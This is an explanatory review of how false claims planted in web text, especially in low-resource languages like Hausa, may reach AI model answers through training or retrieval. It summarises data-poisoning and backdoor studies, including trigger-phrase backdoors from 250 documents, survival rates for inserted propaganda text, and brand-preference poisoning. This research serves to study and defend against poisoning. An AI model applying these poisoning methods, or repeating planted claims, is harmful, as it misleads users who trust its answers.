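# Whether claims planted in one language surface in AI answers in others, and how weak safety training in low-resource languages matters

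## How a claim written in one language can reach an answer in another

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. They answer in dozens of languages, although most of the text they learned from is in English and a few other widely published languages. A model can often use what it learned in one language to answer in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. This is useful for ordinary knowledge, but it also means that a falsehood published in one language might turn up in answers to people who could not have read the original. Some publishers may count on this when they plant text, which means publishing it so that models will learn it or retrieve it.

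In an invented example, a website in northern Nigeria publishes a false story, only in Hausa, that a batch of measles vaccine killed eleven children in a town in Katsina State and that the hospital hid the deaths. Some months later, a nurse in Leeds who has heard a rumour from a patient asks an AI assistant in English whether a measles vaccine killed children in Katsina. Hausa is the source language, in which the claim appeared, and English is the query language, in which the user asks.

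For the nurse to get the false story back, a program has to collect the page, and the page has to survive filtering. A model then has to learn the claim in training, or a search has to find the page when the nurse asks. The claim has to come out in English. And nothing along the way may correct it or hold it back. Each step works only on what the step before let through, so the chances multiply:

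P(surfaces) = P(collected) × P(kept, if collected) × P(learned or retrieved, if kept) × P(comes out in English, if learned or retrieved) × P(not corrected or withheld, if it comes out)

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of succeeding, the story would reach an answer about 3% of the time. Those odds are made up, but multiplying the steps this way helps in interpreting experiments, because most experiments start partway through the chain. When researchers put a false sentence directly into a training set, they guarantee the first two steps, so the rate they find applies only to the remaining three.

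### The training route

On the training route, the claim enters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This route starts with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. The best-known public archive comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Many language models have used Common Crawl's data as a primary source of training text, usually after other people have cleaned it. Each crawl is a sample of the web, so a small Hausa site with few links pointing to it may never be included. Outsiders can mostly only guess what else the large companies collect because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, developers disclose little about their training data.

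Filtering is easier to follow, at least for one open collection. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents every step used to turn 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 20 terabytes of text in over a thousand languages other than English. The program drops addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, extracts each page's text, and runs a classifier to predict its language. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either dropped or filed under another one. Pages in languages it does cover must still meet a minimum confidence score, and for Swahili the cut-off that worked best removed almost 65% of the data.

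Next the program groups near-identical documents within each language and keeps one from each group, so fifty copies of the Katsina story on fifty websites shrink to one. But Penedo and colleagues also recorded how large each group was, and they repeat some of the surviving documents up to ten times in the final training data. They give extra weight to the group sizes from which their quality filters removed the least. In French, these were pages that had been copied a moderate number of times, rather than those that appeared once or were copied most. The pattern was similar, with some shifts, in most other languages they checked. With this recipe, a moderate amount of copying could therefore increase the story's weight even after deduplication. Because the program compares documents only within one language, an English translation of the story would count as a separate document.

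The quality filters check how often words repeat, how long words are, whether lines end in punctuation, and whether the page has at least two of the language's very common words. For languages whose data contained many stray pages in other languages, a further filter checks for words peculiar to the language. None of these rules tests whether the text is true, so they let fluent lies through and may remove truthful pages made up of menus and half-sentences.

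The text that survives goes into the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Penedo and colleagues used the list from Google's Gemma models, which has around 250,000 entries. A common English word is usually one token. Words in a language that was scarce in the text used to build the list tend to split into several, so token counts in different languages are only roughly comparable.

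Pretraining comes next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as the first stage of development and often the one that takes the most data and computing power. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right token becomes slightly more likely next time. The model does not store the story as a record with a date and a source. If the town's name often appears near the Hausa words for vaccine and death, the model becomes more likely to produce those words together, but a single page among billions may not change the weights enough to affect an answer.

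Planted text can also enter a model after its original pretraining. Developers who want a model for African languages sometimes train one from scratch, but they also take an existing multilingual model and train it by the same method on more text in the target languages, which is called continued pretraining. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes both practices. The corpus for continued pretraining is much smaller than the original one, so a planted page makes up a larger share of it.

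After pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the answers they prefer. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Developers don't inspect the weights during safety training to check what the model has learned about a particular subject, such as a hospital in Katsina.

The remaining step is recall. The nurse asks in English, but the model, if it learned the claim at all, learned it from Hausa text. Training must have linked the two languages closely enough for an English question to bring up the story. Names probably help, since "Katsina" is spelled the same in both. If the story doesn't come up, there are two possible explanations, and *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about Nigeria, was designed to tell them apart. The paper uses "knowledge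 effect" for cases where a model fails on a fact in every language because it never learned it, and "language effect" for cases where it answers correctly in English but wrongly in Yorùbá. The Katsina story needs the same check with the languages reversed. If an English answer omits the story, the model may never have learned it or may recall it only when asked in Hausa, and one has to ask in Hausa to find out which.

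It also matters that the story exists only in Hausa. If someone had translated it into English, an English answer could repeat the translation without any transfer between languages.

### The retrieval route

An assistant is a system built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, the model, from ChatGPT, the system, which adds features such as web access and content processing. When the nurse's question sets off a web search, the system fetches some pages and adds passages from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. On this retrieval route, the Hausa page has to be in the search index and rank for the question, but it need not be in any training set.

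Language is an obstacle when the search engine ranks pages. An English query most easily finds English pages, and the Hausa story comes up only if the search engine matches across languages or the assistant also searches in Hausa. Someone who asks in Hausa doesn't face this obstacle. According to a news report, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Google extended AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers in its search engine, to Hausa and Yorùbá in March 2026. Once the page is in the model's context, the model can put the claim into English by translating the text, which is much easier than recalling something from training.

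So the same assistant can answer the nurse differently depending on whether it searches. A page published in the morning can affect a search-based answer that afternoon, but it can't affect what the model has learned until the next round of training. One page may be enough for retrieval. The user may see a link to the page and can judge the source, whereas a claim from the model's weights comes without one. If the website removes the story, retrieval should stop once the index updates, but a model that has learned the story keeps it until someone retrains or edits the model. Searching can also help the nurse by finding a denial that the health ministry published after the model's training ended. But the Hausa story may be the only thing anyone has written on the subject, in which case the search supplies a falsehood that the model had not learned.

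The routes draw on much of the same text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) write that state-run news is plentiful and free to read, so it ends up both in training corpora and in the material that retrieval systems search. They add that in several small languages, the outlets of one or a few states supply a noticeable part of all the available text.

When the Hausa story is the only text on its subject, it fills what Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a data void. In *Data Voids*, they applied the term to search engine queries for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The idea extends easily to language models: a data void is a topic or a language with so little reliable text that a few pages can dominate what a model or search engine finds. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* applies it to chatbots and the Pravda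 network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that NewsGuard suspects of planting text for models. It argues that for a false claim to appear, a user has to ask something highly specific about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's guardrails have to fail. The nurse's question easily meets the conditions about the topic, because newspapers do not report that nothing happened at a hospital, so at first no other coverage in any language competes with a story about an invented event.

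### How web text is spread over languages

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, regardless of how many people speak it. Azime and colleagues point out that some researchers also consider social and political circumstances and the tools that exist for a language. Hausa is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers. Afolabi and colleagues found that the Nigerian languages they studied have ten to a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers.

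English, by contrast, accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages but only 18% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. The two figures for English need not agree, since one counts pages and the other counts websites. Both are imprecise. Common Crawl's statistics, for instance, rely on a detector that recognises 160 languages, a small fraction of those in use, and they count each page only under its main language. Common Crawl says that its data has always leaned towards English.

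Non-English data is also unevenly distributed across languages. Azime and colleagues count 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb2 as Russian and about 7% as French. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%, though Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Penedo and colleagues list 1,868 combinations of language and script, of which only 203 have 10,000 documents or more. In 70% of all the combinations, over half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

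Hausa has a lot of text data for an African language. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports a collection of 1.54 billion Hausa tokens and places the language in its top tier. The English FineWeb corpus has over 15 trillion tokens, about ten thousand times as many, but the ratio is rough because the collectors and probably the tokenizers differ. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) lists only 157,000 words from the BBC's Hausa site and 487,000 from the newspaper *Leadership*'s Hausa site. These are better read as counts of what collectors have gathered, since the BBC has surely published far more Hausa than that.

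A thousand false articles of 500 words, or roughly a million tokens, would make up one token in 15 million of the English corpus but about one in 1,500 of the Hausa collection, which is why people worry. But a multilingual model trains on all its languages together, so a million Hausa tokens have no more weight than a million English ones unless the developers repeat the Hausa text to make up for its scarcity. The planted articles make up a larger share only of the Hausa text. That should matter most when someone asks in Hausa, or when a developer continues pretraining on Hausa alone. For the nurse, the lack of any other account of the hospital may matter more than how little Hausa text there is.

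### Three questions about the Hausa story

Worries about claims planted in small languages often combine two questions that need separate evidence. Whether the story surfaces for someone in Katsina who asks in Hausa depends on how easily a few pages can dominate a small body of text. It can reach the nurse in Leeds only if the model transfers it between languages or a search engine looks beyond English. A model could therefore repeat the story freely in Hausa without ever producing it in English.

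Whether safeguards catch the story is a separate question, and it has to be answered for each language. The usual measure of safety training is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and a model may decline fewer of them in Hausa than in English. But the nurse's question is not harmful, and refusing it would not help her. She needs the assistant to tell her that the story is false, or at least that it has no reliable source for it. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model will do this, since one that readily gives dangerous instructions in Hausa might still be careful about unsupported news. She also asks and gets her answer in English, so the model's English safety behaviour may be what matters in her case, even though the claim began in Hausa.

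## How much planted text is in the training data of small languages

Nobody can count planted text directly, because web pages aren't labeled with their publishers' intentions. Researchers instead count pages from publishers they have reason to watch, then try to estimate how many of those pages reach a training set. The widest count covers state media, the outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences.

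### State media in small-language corpora

To build WORLDSTATEMEDIA (October 2026), Li and colleagues started with State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They asked a language model for each outlet's web address and checked the answers by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses. Then they pulled every matching page from FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. Others had already filtered both collections for training, so developers could use these pages as they are, and counting them is more informative than counting pages in raw crawls. The dataset contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeat captures of the same address, nearly all in English.

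Li and colleagues reduce State Media Monitor's seven grades to two, controlled and independent. The independent group includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. Their shares for some of the languages look like this:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
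| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| Tatar | 161,000 | under 0.1% | 100% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure amounts to only about 30,000 pages, whereas the 1% for Russian is about seven million. State media can reach a high share only if the corpus is small and a government publishes in the language on sites that a crawler can read. Tibetan and Tatar have the same number of pages, but state media supply 4.4% of the Tibetan pages and almost none of the Tatar ones.

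These state media figures do not measure planted text. State outlets also publish football results and weather forecasts, they write mostly for human readers, and a page from a controlled outlet may be accurate. In Hausa, over 97% of the state media pages come from independent outlets, presumably the Hausa services of foreign public broadcasters. Those outlets would be more likely to correct the Katsina story than to repeat it.

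The controlled category also includes the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, which State Media Monitor moved out of the independent group in 2025. The Uyghur percentage alone therefore doesn't show whose version of events dominates, and about two-fifths of the Uyghur state media pages have no label. A list of official outlets will also miss sites with hidden backers, which are the most likely to carry planted text. The count does show that a handful of publishers can supply a large part of the usable text in a language. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight and colleagues examined whether this changes a model's answers.

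In English, Li and colleagues could also follow the mix over time. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, which sounds like a flood of propaganda. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these out, controlled outlets went from roughly 0.14% of the corpus to 0.18%, while independent ones dropped from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers who shut out crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) supports that explanation with a check of 3,668 news outlets: 58.0% of the politically neutral ones barred OpenAI's crawler, against 4.1% of right-leaning ones. (Common Crawl uses a different crawler, so the rates for its archive may differ.)

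The collection of other languages stops in mid-2024, before most of this happened. If the broadcasters behind those Hausa pages have since blocked crawlers too, a newer Hausa corpus could contain much less professional news, even if no one planted any text.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a better candidate for deliberately planted text, though researchers disagree about whether its operators meant to influence AI models. It publishes no original articles, only bulk copies of material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the network published just over 15 million articles between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages, and was adding about 18,000 a day by the end of that period. CheckFirst, a Finland-based company, was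 already tracking the network when the European Union sanctioned the firm behind it in July 2025, and the sanctions don't seem to have slowed it much.

The network's largest editions are in widely used languages. The English-language hub has 2.4 million articles, and the Spanish, French, German and US editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. Together these five hold roughly two-fifths of the network's articles, in languages where other text dilutes them most. A much smaller edition could still be large relative to the other text in its language, but checking this would require counting both.

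The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, but only in English. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports around 40,000 archived pages from the English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year before. DFRLab links the growth to a site map that makes the pages easy for crawlers to find. Still, 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion, and probably 2 or 3% of what the English site had published by then. DFRLab expects the resulting imbalance to be "even clearer" in other languages, which is plausible, but it gives no counts for them. If crawlers archived the same share of a small edition with 40,000 articles, the archive would contain about 1,000 of its pages.

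DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned any such text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model not trained as an assistant, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. This was impossible for Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. In the clearest case, the model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

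Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. The sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, use JavaScript to load their articles. Common Crawl's program doesn't run JavaScript, so the several archived pages DFRLab opened had no article text. Some press releases on Glassbridge sites loaded as ordinary text, however, and the model could complete one about a Chinese state television documentary nearly verbatim.

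DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". That is fair for the RT article, because the model must have seen the text somewhere, though not necessarily through Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied it. For Pravda, the audit shows only that pages are in an archive that developers draw from. A model that can't recite an article may still have picked up its claims, because models memorise only a small part of their training text word for word. All of these tests were in English.

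Planted claims can also enter training data through Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality text. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions. Russian had 922 and Ukrainian 580. Bashkir and Tatar, two minority languages of Russia, had 28 and 25. French also had 28, although its edition is vastly larger. DFRLab interprets the Bashkir and Tatar links as a sign that the network targets audiences within Russia, but they could equally come from editors who wanted a source for local news and found few others. Training on Wikipedia also exposes a model only to the sentence that cites the article, which may be true, and not to the article itself.

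### How much survives crawling and curation

Counts from web archives don't account for filtering, which removes most pages before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text survives when outsiders insert it into web pages they do not own. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found that 3.4% had room for such text. They then simulated the insertion on copies of the pages and ran the copies through the steps used to build Dolma 3, an open English training set. The inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters.

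Multiplying these gives 0.13%, the chance that a page taken at random from the crawl could carry inserted text into the training set. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate assumes an insertion on every suitable page in the crawl, so it is an upper limit on what such a campaign could reach and doesn't measure how much planted text is there now.

For someone who publishes on their own website, the 3.4% is irrelevant, and the remaining steps imply that around 4% of the text gets through once a crawler has collected it. This rate depends heavily on language. One filter kept only English pages and removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. A multilingual pipeline would sort many of those pages into other corpora. Without the English filter, the survival rate would be closer to 10% if the quality filter treated other languages the same way,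 which is not a safe assumption. Graf and colleagues tested one pipeline for one language, and they say that others may give different results.

Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. The researchers also tested this step and found that it destroyed gibberish and other unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

### What the planted text competes with

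A planted page's influence also depends on the quality of the text around it, which is poor in many small languages. *Quality at a Glance* (2022) reported a manual audit of 205 corpora collected from the web. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Filtering has improved since, but not for every language. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora for Lombard, a language of northern Italy, found that less than a quarter of most web-scraped samples was usable. If three-quarters of a corpus is menus, gibberish or the wrong language, a set of fluent false articles has four times the share of the usable text that it has of the whole corpus.

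Wikipedia has the same problem in places. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, applied filters that developers normally reserve for the open web to every edition except English, which removed 29% of the articles. The filters removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 pages, many of which contained only the word for "reference". They also removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, mostly near-identical pages written by bots. But size didn't predict quality, as Swedish lost 47% while 113 of the editions in the least-resourced languages were in the best of four quality groups. Tatariya and colleagues take this as a sign of dedicated moderators, who would presumably also notice a suspicious new article.

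Machine translation accounts for much of the rest. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) looked for sentences that appear online in several languages. In the ten languages with the least data, these sentences appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most, which suggests that many of the small-language versions came from bulk translation. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) flagged 44 of 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles (41.5%) as the work of bots or a translation tool, compared with 13.3% of the articles it checked across all languages. It identified bots by user names ending in "bot", which is a crude test. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected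 machine translations.

Translated text is different from planted text, and most of it is clumsy but harmless. But it can bring a false English or Russian claim directly into a small-language corpus, without cross-lingual transfer. DFRLab reports that the Pravda network relies heavily on machine translation.

### Whether small languages are easier to influence

The usual argument is that the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of a small corpus. Graf and colleagues suggest that planted text could reach "greater saturation" in low-resource languages, but neither they nor DFRLab tested this.

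Suppose that 1,000 pages falsely claiming that the measles vaccine is deadly enter each of the Russian and Hausa parts of FineWeb2, and that one page in 10,000 in each language discusses the vaccine accurately. The false pages would make up one page in 700,000 of the Russian text and one in 570 of the Hausa. Since there would be about 70,000 accurate pages in Russian but only 57 in Hausa, the false pages would be 1.4% of the Russian pages about the vaccine and 95% of the Hausa ones.

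If the 1,000 pages instead tell the Katsina story, which has no accurate pages in either language, they make up 100% of the text on the event in both, whatever the size of the corpus. The advantage of planting text in a small language therefore depends on the claim. It is large for a subject that is well covered in big languages and hardly mentioned in small ones, but there is almost none for an invented event with no other coverage in any language.

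The best-known experiment on the subject seems at first to reject the share argument, because its results depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training text included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, and with 100 none did. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest.

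But ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the billions of clean documents didn't teach the models to expect anything else after it, and adding more didn't dilute the effect of the planted ones. A false claim about measles vaccines shares its words with every accurate page on the subject, and each of those pages trains the model towards a different continuation. For such a claim, the ratio of false to true text probably matters as well as the count. DFRLab cites the 250 documents as enough to "compromise the answers" of a large model, which stretches a result about a secret phrase to cover ordinary questions. The Katsina story falls between the two cases. Its combination of town, vaccine and deaths is nearly as unusual as a trigger phrase, but general text about vaccines still has some bearing on it.

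Graf and colleagues tested planted text that is closer to ordinary claims, and their figures allow a rough test of whether the number of planted tokens or their share of the training text matters more. They trained models of several sizes on text containing a small dose of statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often each model then preferred the favoured name. Larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage dose meant more planted tokens. A 65-million-parameter model with a dose of 0.01% trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference for the favoured name rose by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model with a dose of 0.001% trained on about 284,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. When both doses were ten times larger, the preferences rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points respectively.

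The number of planted tokens therefore predicted the effect much better than their share of the training data did, at least in these pairs. Another pair fits this pattern less well. With 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens, a 150-million-parameter model moved 16.0 points and a 1.3-billion-parameter model moved 11.2. Model size and the total amount of training text also varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Models trained on clean text barely preferred either company, so the planted statements had no strong consensus to overcome. Later training on chat and safety examples left the largest model only about 3 points above its clean counterpart. When the web is fairly neutral between two companies, the number of planted pages seems to matter more than the size of the corpus, but the result could be quite different for a claim that thousands of accurate pages contradict.

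Developers can multiply planted text by repeating scarce data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers repeated scarce text up to 2.5 times. They used their Latvian text about 2.35 times and their English text once, so 1,000 planted Latvian pages would have counted as about 2,350. The last quarter of training also used an even mix of languages, so much of the small-language text came near the end. That could help planted text persist because less training would follow it, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a planted behaviour. However, Bergmanis and colleagues blocked known propaganda sites before these steps.

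If a model that learns many languages at once can carry facts between them, the 70,000 Russian pages on the vaccine, and the English ones, count against the false claim along with the 57 accurate Hausa pages when someone asks in Hausa. The same ability that could spread a planted claim from Hausa to other languages could also bring the correction into Hausa. A claim about measles vaccines in general would face that correction, but the Katsina story would not.

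## Invented facts planted during pretraining

On the training route, the Katsina story has to pass from Hausa to English inside the model before it can reach the nurse. To measure how often that happens, researchers need to know how many times a fact appeared in the training text and in which languages. Nobody knows this exactly for real facts, so researchers usually count the documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,197 facts in 12 languages and compared the counts with the answers of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The more documents mentioned a fact, the more likely OLMo was to recall it (the correlation with the logarithm of the count was 0.93). OLMo also recalled some facts that were rare in the query language, and Liu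 and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because English and French spell "France" and "Paris" the same way, so one count covers both languages, and a page containing both words may not state the fact at all.

Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, so no page on the web mentions it. If a model answers questions about Cultramive better than chance, it must have learned the answers from sentences the researchers planted, and they know how many they planted in each language. The Hausa story also describes something that never happened, so planting invented facts is probably as close to it as a laboratory test will get.

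### What a foreign exposure is worth

Gaber and colleagues wrote 64 templates for facts about things such as companies, podcasts and tools, and used language models to turn them into 2,048 invented facts. For each fact and language, a model then wrote 200 to 300 documents, such as forum replies and advertisements, that state or imply the fact. The documents average about 20 tokens. The invented names appear in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic forms of a name share no tokens.

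The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in English and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in a second language, Arabic or Russian, with a different combination for each group. In one group, for example, each fact appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English, as the Katsina story might appear in Hausa and never in English. The researchers mixed the planted documents into ordinary web text, half in English and half in the second language, and trained models on it from scratch. The smaller models have 360 million parameters and were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and the larger ones have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 140 billion. A fact that appears 1,000 times in one language takes up about 20,000 tokens, or one token in 360,000 for the smaller models and one in 7 million for the larger.

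After training, each model answered five multiple-choice questions per fact in each language, with four options per question. Gaber and colleagues then fitted a straight-line equation to the results for all the facts:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + ε

Here A is the query language and B is the other language. N_A and N_B are the number of times the fact appeared in each, α is the predicted accuracy with no exposures, and ε is the error. β_A is the accuracy gained from one native exposure (one in the query language), and β_B is the accuracy gained from one foreign exposure.

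If n native exposures raise accuracy as much as m foreign ones, then β_A × n = β_B × m, and so n/m = β_B/β_A. That ratio, as a percentage, is the equivalence score:

equivalence score = 100 × β_B/β_A

A score of 100% means that reading about Cultramive in Arabic helps a model answer in English as much as reading about it in English would, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Dividing by β_A keeps a model from appearing better at transfer just because it learns all facts better. The researchers report each model's average score across the two directions.

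The scores were very low: 0.9% for English and Arabic at 360 million parameters, 1.9% for English and Russian at the same size, and 5.9% for English and Arabic at 7 billion. In the small English-Arabic model, the fitted line gives a gain of 49 percentage points in English accuracy for 1,000 English exposures and 0.3 points for 1,000 Arabic ones. The 0.9% score has a 95% range of −5.5% to 7.4%, so it is indistinguishable from zero. That range accounts only for the choice of facts and questions, because the researchers could afford just one training run per setting. They take the larger model's 5.9% as a sign that scale weakens the barrier somewhat, but it is only five points above the smaller model's score, and they also advise against interpreting differences of a few points.

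At 5.9%, 1,000 foreign exposures have about the same effect as 59 native ones. This conversion is rough because it treats every exposure as equal, when early exposures add far more than later ones. When Gaber and colleagues trained models on one language, accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

The researchers also fitted a curve in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of N_A + s × N_B + 1, where s is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth. The curve matched the data much better than the straight line did, but it put the larger model's score at 0.09% instead of 5.9%. On that estimate, 1,000 foreign exposures are worth about one native exposure. Gaber and colleagues still prefer the straight line because the curve has three adjustable numbers that can compensate for one another, which makes the estimate of s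 unreliable.

The two estimates imply similar accuracy for a fact that never appears in the query language, even though they look irreconcilable. On the curve, the first native exposure raises accuracy so much that going from none to 0.9 brings log(1.9)/log(1,001), or about 9%, of the gain from 1,000 native exposures. On the straight line, the figure is 5.9%. In English-only training, the smaller model went from 34% to 96% accuracy, a gain of about 60 points. If the larger model's native gain was similar, 1,000 exposures in Arabic alone would add roughly four to six points to its accuracy in English. This estimate is for questions that list the right answer among four options. The nurse types an open question, which is harder for a model to answer when it has learned the fact only weakly.

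### Why facts stay in one language

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, so a low score could come from any of these differences. To find out which, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They doubled the token list, giving every token a twin with a different number, then encoded half the text with the original tokens and half with the twins. The copies have the same words and grammar, and split words into tokens in the same places. But "vaccine" in one copy and "vaccine" in the other start out as unrelated symbols to the model, as an English word and its Arabic translation do.

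*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) had already used cloned languages of this kind. It argued that a model that can't generalise between two identical languages is unlikely to do so between different ones, whereas success with clones would prove little about real languages. The models of Gaber and colleagues failed this easier test. The smaller model scored −2.6% and the larger −1.5%, and the researchers treat such small negative values as zero. The score was still only −0.1% when both copies consisted of the same documents, apart from the planted ones.

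So separate token sets are enough to keep facts apart, even without differences in grammar or culture. The next experiments measured how much sharing would remove the barrier. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts (960 of them in the smaller model). The researchers tied some of the numbers in each token's embedding to the corresponding numbers in its twin's, so that they were always equal. With 20% of the numbers tied, the score was 8.6%, and with 50% it was 82.7%. Fully sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of running text, brought the score to 59.9%.

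Training does not create these links, and it partly weakens them if they are present at the start. When each pair of twins started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the score reached 78.6%, compared with 100% for fully shared tokens.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether translations help a model connect duplicate sets of tokens that mean the same things. They gave models of up to about a billion parameters passages in one token set followed by the same passages in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly. With two sets, however, this did not improve their predictions of ordinary text, which it should have done if the models had merged what they learned from each set. With eight sets, the billion-parameter model improved only when translation pairs made up at least half of its training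 text. The study measured text prediction rather than recall of facts, but its results make it doubtful that the many machine translations on the web do much to connect a model's languages.

For real languages, Gaber and colleagues merged the token sets by having a program use a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one before training. The program kept the Arabic word order and grammar, so the Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary". As a check, they repeated this with a shuffled dictionary, so that the two languages shared tokens but not meanings.

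| Language pair and model size | Original script | Word-by-word translation | Shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-Arabic, 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| English-Arabic, 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% | not tested |
| English-Russian, 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |

Word-by-word translation raised the score in every case, and most of the gain disappeared when the dictionary was wrong. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it changed the score by −0.3%. The gain therefore depends on the shared tokens meaning the same thing in both languages.

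Gaber and colleagues call separate token sets "a fundamental barrier", and the results with two copies of English support this. But removing the barrier between English and Arabic brought the score only to 12.6%, compared with 100% for fully shared copies of English. Tying half of each embedding worked very well for the copies but gave 1.7% with the translated Arabic. Most of the obstacle between real languages must therefore come from something else, perhaps word order and grammar, or the many words that have no single translation. A developer who adopted the method to help Arabic speakers would also make planted Arabic claims easier to recall in English.

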